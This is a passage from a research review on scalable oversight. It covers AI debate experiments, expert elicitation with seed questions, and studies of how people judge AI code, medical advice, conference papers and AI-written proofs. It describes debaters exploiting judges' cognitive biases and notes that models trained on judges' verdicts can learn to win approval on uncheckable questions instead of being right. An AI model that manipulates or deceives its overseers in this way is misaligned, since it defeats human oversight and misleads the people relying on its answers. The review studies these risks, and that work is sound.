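Group members may have tended to make the same mistakes, which would lower this figure, but hardly as far as 62%. Many groups must have included someone who had the right answer but could not convince the others. So these questions had an answer key but low demonstrability, at least for people without expertise or a way to look things up.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that was not quite significant, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the models already knew many of the facts from training, so the debates gave them little new information. Even after its fall, Claude was far more accurate than the people.

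Researchers held discussions among panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, having instructed some copies to hold true beliefs and others false ones. A copy that was alone in giving the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a copy that was alone in giving the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, this pattern reversed. Some of the copies may just have been following their instructions, but agreement among copies of one model is still poor evidence that their answer is right.

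The questions in this experiment were neat, each pairing one true statement with one false one, and the messy parts were the judges' ignorance and mistaken beliefs. The researchers wrote the statements without having experts check them, so a few may be mislabeled as true or false. An expert would probably have found most of the questions easy, unlike a decision on which experts disagree.

### Detective stories and the effect of presentation

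When a judge cannot check the decisive claim, the way debaters present their case may matter more. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 people. Each read one debate about a detective story, but not the story itself, and decided which of two suspects was guilty. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original puzzle had found most suspicious.

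The researchers produced 68 debates about four stories and, in 64 of them, rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias. Some versions kept returning to an early piece of information, and others used logical fallacies, technical jargon or extra length. These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant by itself.

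The longer versions also added a supporting reason, so presentation was not quite the only thing that changed. The researchers had also kept only rewritten debates that shifted at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of techniques selected because they seemed to work.

A shift of this size does not necessarily reduce accuracy. If 60% of judges would pick the culprit after an ordinary debate, a technique that moves verdicts by 8.6 points would raise that share to about 69% when the truthful side uses it and lower it to about 51% when the other side does. If both sides use it equally often, the average stays at 60%. Accuracy falls only if the side with the wrong answer uses such techniques more often or benefits more from them. That seems likely when that side has less evidence to offer, but the experiment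 did not test what debaters would learn to do.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Differences between the stories, rather than speaking order, could explain this gap, because the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and always spoke second in the other two. If the two groups were about the same size, overall accuracy was around 52%, little better than guessing.

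Participants who explained their verdicts by referring to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. This fits the idea that people judge better when they can focus on something concrete. It might also mean that some stories had more obvious physical clues.

A detective story is messy because the evidence allows several interpretations, but it is still curated, since its author has decided who did it and included enough clues to work that out. Real investigators do not know whether a decisive clue exists and may never find out whether they were right.

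### Comparing these scores with those from QuALITY

It is tempting to line up these results with the debates about hidden stories.

| Accuracy of human judges (%) | Before or without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, hidden stories | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 61–63 | 60 | 70 |
| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar science | 41–51 | 49 | 58 |

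Accuracy after debate falls with each row of the table, as the argument about checkable claims predicts. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to show that messier questions caused the drop. The judges in the first row saw verified quotations and arguments selected for persuasiveness. In the other two experiments, the researchers deliberately recruited people with opposing or mistaken beliefs, which affected how accurate the judges were at the start and how hard they were to persuade, so different participants would have produced different scores on the same questions. The table leaves out the detective stories because that experiment had no consultancy and did not measure accuracy without a debate.

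Debate's lead over consultancy is more consistent, at ten points in the first two rows and nine in the third. It persisted even when there was no hidden story to quote from, which is encouraging for debate. Such close agreement is probably a coincidence, since the margins of error are wide and the two groups in the last row started ten points apart. All of these experiments also used questions with one right answer and consultants who were wrong about half the time.

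To isolate the effect of demonstrability, researchers would have to keep the judges, debaters and protocol the same and vary only the questions. They could first give the questions to small groups and record how often one member with the right answer convinces the rest. If judges did worse after debates on the questions where this rarely happened, that would directly support the argument.

### Questions without an answer key

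The year before their study of unfamiliar science, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used questions with no answer key in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They collected 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas but also contentious questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models debated them, and Claude 3.5 Haiku decided who won.

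The researchers filtered even these questions. To find out what each model believed, they asked it every question five times and then reworded the question. They dropped any question on which a model's answer changed after the rewording, which left 145. This may well have removed some of the most ambiguous questions.

Without an answer key, researchers cannot measure accuracy to compare with scores from QuALITY, but they can still detect some faults. When one debater could read the other's latest argument before replying, the judge favoured whoever spoke second. Speaking order has no bearing on whether an action is right, so this preference is evidence of unreliable judging.

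When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose views opposed the debating model's own and let the model choose a side, it also tended to choose the one the judge would like. Scoring against an answer key would penalise this whenever the judge was wrong, but subjective questions have no answer key.

Models won debates more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. However, when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as better, especially in clarity and relevance. If the winning arguments were not better, the judge may have preferred them because it shared the debaters' beliefs, which is plausible for models trained on similar data. Such a judge would favour sincere debaters even when their shared belief was wrong.

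## What expert elicitation shows about checkable and uncheckable questions

Governments and companies sometimes need a figure that nobody can measure, such as how toxic a new chemical is to humans or how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea. Expert elicitation is a documented procedure for collecting experts' estimates of such figures, expressed as probabilities. The people who run it want to know how reliable an expert is on questions without a known answer, but they can only measure reliability on questions that have one. Researchers who study AI oversight have much the same problem.

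The best-documented solution is the classical model, which Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology and two colleagues first proposed in 1988. Analysts have since used it with more than a hundred expert panels, so there is a long record of how much one can learn about uncheckable questions from checkable ones.

### How the classical model works

Experts on a panel answer two kinds of questions. Target questions are the ones the client needs answered. Seed questions come from the same field. The experts do not know the answers to these, but the analysts already do or soon will.

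*Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke 2018) describes a panel of nine experts on the Great Lakes of North America. The panel's 13 seed questions asked about figures such as the weight of fish that commercial boats landed in 2006, which the government had not yet published. Many of the 41 target questions could never be checked against an official report, because they asked what these figures would have been if the St Lawrence Seaway, through which ships brought in invasive species, had never opened.

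General-knowledge questions, such as what the population of Venice is, make poor seed questions. Experts do no better on them than other people, and their scores do not predict how well they will do in their own field.

For each question, an expert gives a low figure that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high figure that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These figures divide the possible values into four intervals with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) explains how analysts turn the answers into two scores.

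Statistical accuracy measures whether the true values fall into the four intervals as often as they should. If sᵢ is the share of N seed questions whose true value fell into interval i, then

mismatch = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The score is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were right would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. Analysts calculate it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near zero means that chance is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

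Informativeness measures how narrow the expert's intervals are. In the simplest version, with rᵢ as the share of the whole plausible range that interval i covers, the score for one question is

informativeness = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

An expert who spreads probability evenly over the plausible range scores zero. Analysts average this score over the seed questions and multiply the average by statistical accuracy to get the expert's weight.

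### An example with two experts

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions about fisheries and one target question about how many tonnes of fish a lake would yield each year if a dam were removed. The plausible range is 0 to 1,000 tonnes. Expert A answers 200, 400 and 600, and Expert B answers 250, 320 and 400. To keep the example short, assume these answers are about as informative as their answers to the seed questions.

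| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True seed values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Informativeness | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Weight | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Probability of more than 400 tonnes | 50% | 5% |

Expert B's ranges are narrower, but they missed four of the ten true values when they should have missed about one. Expert A therefore gets most of the weight, and the combined forecast gives a probability of

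0.73 × 50% + 0.27 × 5% ≈ 38%

that the yield would exceed 400 tonnes. With equal weights it would be about 28%.

In practice, the model also gives no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. Analysts choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast its best score on the seed questions. If the cut-off here were above 0.10, the combined forecast would be Expert A's alone.

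The cut-off often excludes most of a panel. On the Great Lakes panel, statistical accuracy ranged from 0.45 down to a few billionths, and only two of the nine experts received any weight. Those two experts' weighted forecast had a statistical accuracy of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for an equal-weight forecast. Across 49 studies, only 133 of 516 experts scored above 0.05 for statistical accuracy (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*). All 516 knew their subject, but most were poor at saying how uncertain they were.

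### How well the weights perform

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared weighting experts by performance with weighting them equally in 33 studies. On the seed questions used to set the weights, performance weighting did better in all but one study, and its combined score (statistical accuracy times informativeness) was typically 3.36 times as high.

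This comparison overstates how well the weighting works, because any method does well on the data used to fit it. Colson and Cooke therefore used cross-validation. They calculated the weights from about 80% of a study's seed questions, scored the weighted forecast on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split.

| Studies | Performance weights ahead | Typical ratio of combined scores |
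|---|---|---|
| 33 studies, same seed questions | 32 | 3.36 |
| 33 studies, held-out seed questions | 26 | 1.44 |
| 49 studies, held-out seed questions | 42 | 1.63 |

In the 33 studies, the advantage over equal weights therefore fell by about four-fifths, from 236% to 44%. The 49 studies in the last row include these 33.

The remaining advantage of performance weights came from narrower ranges. On held-out questions in the 49 studies, statistical accuracy averaged 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, so a client who cared only about whether the stated probabilities were right would have done slightly better with equal weights.

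Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani ran a larger test in 2014, using every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies. Cooke, who had early access to the results, reported in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (2013) that performance weights did better in 45 studies and that their combined score was typically more than twice as high. Colson and Cooke report that their median estimate was also closer to the true value in 74% of about 75 million comparisons. Those comparisons reuse the same answers many times, so they provide much less evidence than 75 million independent comparisons would.

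There is no ideal way to split the questions. Most studies have only about ten seed questions, so using 80% of them to calculate the weights leaves two for the test. Cooke earlier recommended keeping at least eight for the test, which would leave two for calculating the weights. The typical ratio was above 1 for every size of split that Colson and Cooke tried, but the number of studies in which performance weights did better varied from 19 to 26 out of 33.

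### The critics and Cooke's reply

Robert Clemen first tested in 2008 whether the advantage held on new questions. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights without it, and used them to predict its answer. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng applied the same method to 40 studies in 2009 and found no significant difference.

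Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and used a coin to explain why. One expert says that the coin lands heads 80% of the time, the other says 20%, and it has landed heads and tails equally often. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weights and their combined forecast is 50%. If an analyst removes one tail, the first expert's record looks four times better than the second's, and the combined probability of tails falls to

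0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32%

The analyst then tests this forecast on the removed tail. The reverse happens when a head is removed, so the method always appears to do worse than the 50% it would achieve on new tosses. The objection is sound and explains why Cooke and others moved to larger splits.

Bolger and Rowe (2015) made a more basic criticism in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*. They argued that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to bring much benefit, because a reliable and valid measure of expertise is so hard to construct. In a reply with the same title (2015), Cooke objected that they had ignored the extensive public data on how experts perform.

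Those data do answer the part of the criticism about reliability. To test whether differences between experts were just luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each seed question among a panel's members, 1,000 times per study. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average statistical accuracy would exceed that of 95% of its shuffled versions in only two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

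An individual expert's score can still be unreliable. Cooke calculated that an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time has a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated expert on ten seed questions, and a 24% chance on five. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 16 seed questions, seven experts' weights swung between zero and one depending on which questions the analysts left out. Cooke and colleagues therefore say that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights.

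Cross-validation cannot show that experts who do well on seed questions also do well on target questions, because it only uses some seed questions to predict others. The method's validity therefore remains an open question. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge this, and say that if differences between experts did not persist beyond the seed questions, this would "cast a long shadow" over the method. For now, clients have to judge whether the seed questions are relevant enough to the target questions.

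### When the target values became known

According to Colson and Cooke, researchers later learned the true target values in only two of the 45 studies carried out up to 2006, and in none of the 33 that followed.

Cooke and Goossens describe a case from property investment. Three portfolio managers and two risk analysts estimated 16 office rent indices for Dutch cities (the seed questions) and the rents of 15 properties that the firm managed (the targets). The rents became known a year later. Across all 31 quantities, the performance-weighted forecast had a statistical accuracy of 0.82 and the equal-weight forecast 0.005, but the equal-weight medians were slightly closer to the true values.

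This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the weighted forecast was just one portfolio manager's forecast. Cooke and Goossens do not score the 15 rents separately. The targets were also very similar to the seed questions, since someone who understands office rents in Amsterdam should be able to estimate the rent of an office there.

In other studies, analysts had to extrapolate further. In a study of Dutch flood defences, the seed questions were about how well a model predicted water levels about two metres above the baseline, while the targets concerned levels above 3.5 metres. In a study of space debris, analysts wanted to weight experts' forecasts for the next ten years, so they asked how many pieces had entered orbit in particular past years. The experts did not know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the numbers had varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens consider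 these seed questions a failure, even though they were about the right subject.

A good score may also be weak evidence that an expert is useful. In another study, traders estimated each day's opening price on the Amsterdam stock exchange the evening before. The performance-weighted forecast had a statistical accuracy of 0.95, but the traders predicted the price no better than a simple historical average did.

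### When expert skill carries over

Psychologists have approached the same problem by asking how people acquire skill. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started with opposite views of expert intuition. Kahneman had spent a career studying errors of judgement, and Klein had studied firefighters who make good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough for available cues to indicate what will happen and the person has had long practice with good feedback.

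Nurses who care for premature babies can meet both conditions, because infections have early signs and the nurses soon find out whether a baby was ill. People who pick shares or make long-term political forecasts usually do not meet both. Kahneman and Klein warn that people's confidence in their own judgments is a poor way to tell the two groups apart.

They also point out that a professional may be skilled at some tasks and not at others. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking accounts but poor at sensing fraud. This is a reason to doubt that performance on seed questions carries over to questions analysts can't check, since the ones they can check tend to be those on which experts have had feedback. The expert on fish catches has seen many annual reports, but has had no feedback on what the lakes would be like without the Seaway.

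Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

Forecasting tournaments test this more directly. In the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, thousands of volunteers predicted world events, mostly within the following year. The organisers identified the most accurate 2% or so, whom they called superforecasters, and found that they remained unusually accurate in later years. So skill carries over from some short, clearly defined questions to others. Colson and Cooke think this supports weighting forecasters by performance, since relying on superforecasters means giving everyone else a weight of zero.

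There is much less evidence about long-range questions. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no advantage at short range. Short-range results may therefore indicate where expertise will help over longer periods. But the study compared groups, so it does not show that the best individual forecasters over one year are also the best over 25.

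Vague questions are harder still to study because nobody can score them. Instead of asking whether relations between two countries will get worse, the organisers of a forecasting tournament might ask whether either country will expel the other's ambassador by 1 July. This rewording makes the question possible to score but removes the judgement about what "worse" means. Someone can be good at answering the second question and have little insight into the first.

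### The analogy with oversight experiments

The parts of an elicitation study correspond fairly closely to those of an oversight experiment.

| Expert elicitation | Oversight experiment |
|---|---|
| Expert | Judge, with the help of a protocol such as debate |
| Seed question | Curated question with an answer key |
| Target question | Naturally occurring decision |
| Score on seed questions | Judge accuracy |
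| Test on held-out seed questions | Test on new questions from the same dataset |
| Target value that later becomes known | Real decision that later events show to be right or wrong |

Nearly all the evidence on debate is of the kind in the fifth row. It is good evidence about more questions of that type. For other types, research on expert elicitation suggests choosing test questions from the judge's own field and as close as possible to the decisions that matter. Psychology exam questions are a poor test for someone who will oversee an AI accountant, much as a question about the population of Venice is a poor test for a volcanologist.

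Elicitation researchers also often ask experts about figures that will soon be published. Oversight researchers could similarly have judges assess an AI's advice on real business decisions whose results are due within months. These decisions would still be chosen because they can be checked, as seed questions are, rather than drawn at random, as Gigerenzer and colleagues drew their cities.

The lead of performance weights shrank on new questions because analysts had fitted the weights to particular answers, but it usually did not disappear. Researchers who study debate do adjust instructions and choose tasks on which debate works, but nobody fits a debate to an answer key in the same way. The four-fifths figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how much of debate's lead over consultancy would survive.

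Target questions are also less ambiguous than many decisions people make at work. Cooke and Goossens restrict the method to quantities that someone could measure in principle, such as a chemical's toxicity. If a decision has no correct answer, seed questions can't make up for the lack of one.

The biggest difference is that nobody trains the experts to win the assessor's approval. Their weights depend on how their estimates compare with the true values, not on how convincing they sound. Cooke designed the scoring so that, over many questions, experts can expect the highest weight if they state what they believe. An expert's mistakes on the targets are then likely to resemble those on the seed questions, because both come from the same knowledge and habits of judgement.

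Even here the protection is incomplete, because an expert's answers to the target questions do not affect their statistical accuracy. A consultant with a stake in a chemical company could answer every seed question honestly, earn a high weight, and then understate the toxicity of the company's product. Analysts have to rely on the expert's integrity, or on other experts who don't share that stake.

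An AI trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to behave differently on checkable and uncheckable questions, because developers can reward it for being right when there is an answer key but only for persuading the judge when there isn't. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators caught far fewer of a model's wrong answers after such training. Developers would have to measure a judge's score on seed questions again after every round of training, and the score would still not show which wrong answers the AI had learned to make the judge accept on questions that nobody can check.

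## How people judge AI work and expert work in practice

Many professionals judge difficult work without an answer key. Software maintainers, for example, accept or reject other people's code, and conference committees choose among research papers. Studies of these decisions can show what an answer key leaves out and how much competent people disagree. But few of these studies tested an oversight protocol, and some measured the quality of an AI's work rather than anyone's skill at judging it.

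### Code that passes its tests

When a programmer proposes a change to an open-source project, the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official code. Automated tests can show whether the change works. Maintainers also want code that other people can understand and extend, and whether a change meets that standard is partly a matter of opinion.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has compared these two standards twice. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave 18 real tasks from two large projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Human programmers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each task. The model passed the programmers' own tests 38% of the time. METR then examined 15 of the model's changes by hand and found none ready to merge.

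| Problem found in the AI's change | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults of quality | 64% | 50% |

The percentages are very rough because the last column covers only four changes. Still, passing the tests was good evidence that the main function worked but almost no evidence that the rest worked properly. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a change that had passed, about a third of the average time for a whole task.

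One task was to write a function that extracts part of a text without splitting an emoji in two. The AI's version first checked the type of each input, and the human's did not. Tests can show whether the function returns the right characters, but whether the extra checks are prudent or clutter depends on the project's conventions.

The reviewers in this study were METR's own researchers, who knew that an AI had written the code. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three projects and did not tell them who had written each change. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, now an old model. The changes addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to grade solutions to real programming problems.

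The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided the AI models' merge rates by 0.68. The share of AI changes that passed the tests exceeded the share that maintainers would merge by 34.9 percentage points before this adjustment and by 24.2 points after it. If A is the average share that passed and M the average share that maintainers would merge, then

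A − M = 34.9 and A − M/0.68 = 24.2

so A is about 58% and M about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes, and METR's margins of error don't include that uncertainty. The adjusted gap would still be about 16 points if the true figure were 55%, and about 30 points if it were 81%.

Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others because the code, despite passing the tests, broke something else or did not solve the problem. OpenAI points out that tests taken from real projects can also be too strict, but METR checked 27 issues and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change.

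METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the AI. But each model had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise the code after hearing the maintainers' objections. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

These findings mainly concern the AI's work, but they also bear on how researchers score judges. Elasky and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed hidden tests, which is reasonable for a competition problem, where passing is the whole aim. If a judge perfectly predicted the test results in METR's sample, an experiment that scored judges against those results would report 100% accuracy. But if, as METR assumed, maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests, the judge would still disagree with them about roughly 35 of every 100 changes. Some of those disagreements would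 reflect the maintainers' inconsistency, but the adjusted gap suggests that most would not.

The 68% figure is the study's only finding about judges. Maintainers had previously accepted all 47 human-written changes, so treating those earlier decisions as an answer key would mean that the experts in the study were wrong about a third of the time. A better explanation is that the changes were borderline, since the maintainers rated them, on average, 90% of the way to being ready to merge. The reviewers may also have been stricter than they would have been at work because the code was old and the usual automatic checks were missing.

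### Medical advice

In medicine, an AI's accuracy can be a poor guide to the accuracy of the people who consult it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) asked 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to read descriptions of medical problems, name conditions that might explain the symptoms, and choose what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use one of three language models, and the rest used whatever sources they liked.

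| Correct answers (%) | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a relevant condition | 94.9 | under 34.5 |
| Choosing what to do | 56.3 | under 44.2 |

People with a model did no better than those without one. The first column shows the AI's ability, but the drop in the second only partly reflects bad judgement of the AI's answers. Participants often left out symptoms when they described the problem, so the model had less information than when the researchers gave it the full text. Others received a correct suggestion and did not use it, which is a failure of judgement.

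The scenarios were also curated. Doctors wrote ten of them and agreed on the best course of action for each. The participants were not ill. A person with real chest pain may not know which symptoms matter and may be too frightened to describe them well, but they also have a stronger reason to ask again.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covered 39,849 visits by real patients to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a tool that read their notes and warned of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed patient records judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This is encouraging evidence about clinicians and the tool together, but it doesn't measure how accurately the clinicians judged the warnings, which would require knowing how often they heeded good ones and ignored bad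 ones.

### Two committees for the same papers

The Nairobi study relied on doctors' opinions because there was no answer key. When experts judge the work, researchers need to know how often a second group of experts would agree. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has measured this twice by sending a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. The papers were ordinary submissions by human researchers, so the results are evidence about the judges, not about an AI's ability.

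Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and re-examine it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, from 2021, in which the committees did not know that another group was reading the same paper.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
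| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random choices | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

About half of the accepted papers would therefore have been different if the conference had repeated the process. The 2021 figure for disagreement may be slightly too low because it counts as agreement the 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 26.6%.

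Some disagreements between the committees came from checkable mistakes rather than ambiguous papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers of the 203 disputed papers what had happened and received feedback on 99. In 48% of responses, the reviewer said that the paper was borderline and the committees had not really disagreed. In 45%, the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in 7% thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed.

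In 24 cases, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. A researcher who filtered out ambiguous papers by keeping only those on which one committee's members agreed would have classed all 24 as clear. Unanimity is stronger evidence that the answer is clear when the question is about a story, because annotators can all find the relevant passage in the same text, than when it is about whether research is important.

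Cortes and Lawrence tried to separate what reviewers shared from what was personal. They treated each score as a sum:

score = quality of the paper as all reviewers see it + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. With differences in leniency (0.24) removed, half of the remaining variation (1.27 of 2.55) came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

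Agreement would not have proved the committees right either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both chose papers by counting their references would always agree and still choose badly. Since there was no list of the papers that deserved acceptance, they looked at how often each paper had been cited seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not correlate significantly with citations. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at recognising weak papers and poor at recognising the best.

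A paper's later citations could serve as a partial answer key, but a crude one, because they depend on fashion as well as merit. Accepted papers also all had fairly high scores, which makes any correlation between scores and citations harder to detect.

### The highest accuracy that disagreement allows

When experts disagree, even a perfect judge cannot match all of their verdicts. Suppose researchers score a judge against the decision of one committee chosen at random. For a given paper, let m be the share of possible committees that would reach the more common decision. The best strategy is always to give that decision, which matches the key with probability m. Two committees disagree about the paper with probability

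2m(1 − m)

If m were the same for every paper, a disagreement rate of 23% would mean that

2m(1 − m) = 0.23, so m ≈ 0.87

No judge could then expect to score above 87%. But the disagreement might be concentrated in fewer papers. If committees decided 46% of papers by coin toss and agreed on the rest, they would also disagree on 23% of papers. The best judge would then be right on the 54% they agreed on and on half of the others, or 77% overall. Any other pattern gives a ceiling between 77% and 87%, and the experiment cannot show where it lies.

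This makes scores on curated and natural decisions hard to compare. In Khan and colleagues' debates, every annotator had agreed with the answer key, so the highest possible score was close to 100%, and human judges reached 88%. A judge who scored 77% against NeurIPS decisions might look much worse but could be doing as well as anyone can. Part of any drop in measured accuracy on real decisions may therefore come from the answer key rather than the judge.

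The same figures show why accuracy alone is a bad measure for this task. The committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average, so a judge who rejected every paper without reading it would match them 77.3% of the time. A second expert committee matched them 77.0% of the time. The experts' knowledge is visible only in the accepted papers. The second committee accepted about half of the papers the first had accepted, while random selection would have accepted only 23% of them.

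Researchers can reduce the noise by asking several committees and using the majority decision as the answer key. This would raise the highest accuracy a judge could reach on papers where most committees lean the same way. But when a paper divides experts evenly, chance would decide the majority, and a judge who chose the other side would be marked wrong for no good reason. For such papers, it would be more informative to ask the judge what share of experts would accept the paper and compare that estimate with the actual share.

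### Hundreds of new proofs

Mathematics should be the easiest field in which to judge an AI's work, because a proof is either valid or not. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts reported progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) notes that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The problems were unsolved, so nobody had picked them for having a known answer.

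OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two relied on the same construction. The Chinese finance site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised another 14, in some cases to repair a proof and in others only to clarify an assumption or update a citation. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the release, had already mentioned a procedure for revising the papers.

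Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn, but this doesn't show what share were wrong or that reviewers caught the errors quickly. All three withdrawals came from a single mistake, and one day is not long enough to read 722 papers. Measuring how good the reviewers were would also require knowing how many errors they missed. By the time of the withdrawal, they had caught every invalid manuscript if there were only three, but just a tenth of them if there were 30. Nobody recorded who had read and approved which manuscript, so there are no individual verdicts to score.

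The results are strong evidence of the model's ability, especially where a computer has checked the proof. About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. None of the three withdrawn papers had such code.

Even with Lean, a person has to decide whether the code proves what the paper claims. theHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on a mathematics forum, quotes Xena's finding that for around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, posed in 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. Lean has checked the proof of the corollary, but a reader who sees only that the paper "comes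 with Lean code" may believe that it has checked a proof of the conjecture too.

Proofs that Lean has checked could provide an answer key for part of an oversight experiment. Mathematicians could read the papers without the code and say which main results were proved, and researchers could compare their verdicts with Lean's results. But where the code proves the main theorem, the right verdict is always "valid", so a judge who accepted everything would score 100%. Researchers would have to add flawed proofs, with either planted or natural errors.

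### The same images with a different task

None of these cases shows how one experiment's results change when only the task changes. The closest direct test comes from research on AI explanations. Researchers there often use a proxy task, an artificial exercise that stands in for the decision people would really make. A common one is to show participants an explanation and ask them to predict what the AI will decide.

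*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task with a decision about the same subject. Participants saw 24 pictures of meals. For each one, a simulated AI indicated whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients, and it was correct for 75% of the meals. Its explanations were either inductive, showing four similar meals for which the AI had the fat content, or deductive, listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

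In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the actual task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with each of the two kinds of explanation in turn.

| Percentages | Proxy task | Actual task |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred inductive explanations | 62 | 37 |
| Correct with inductive explanations when the AI was wrong | 40 | 63 |
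| Correct with deductive explanations when the AI was wrong | 41 | 48 |

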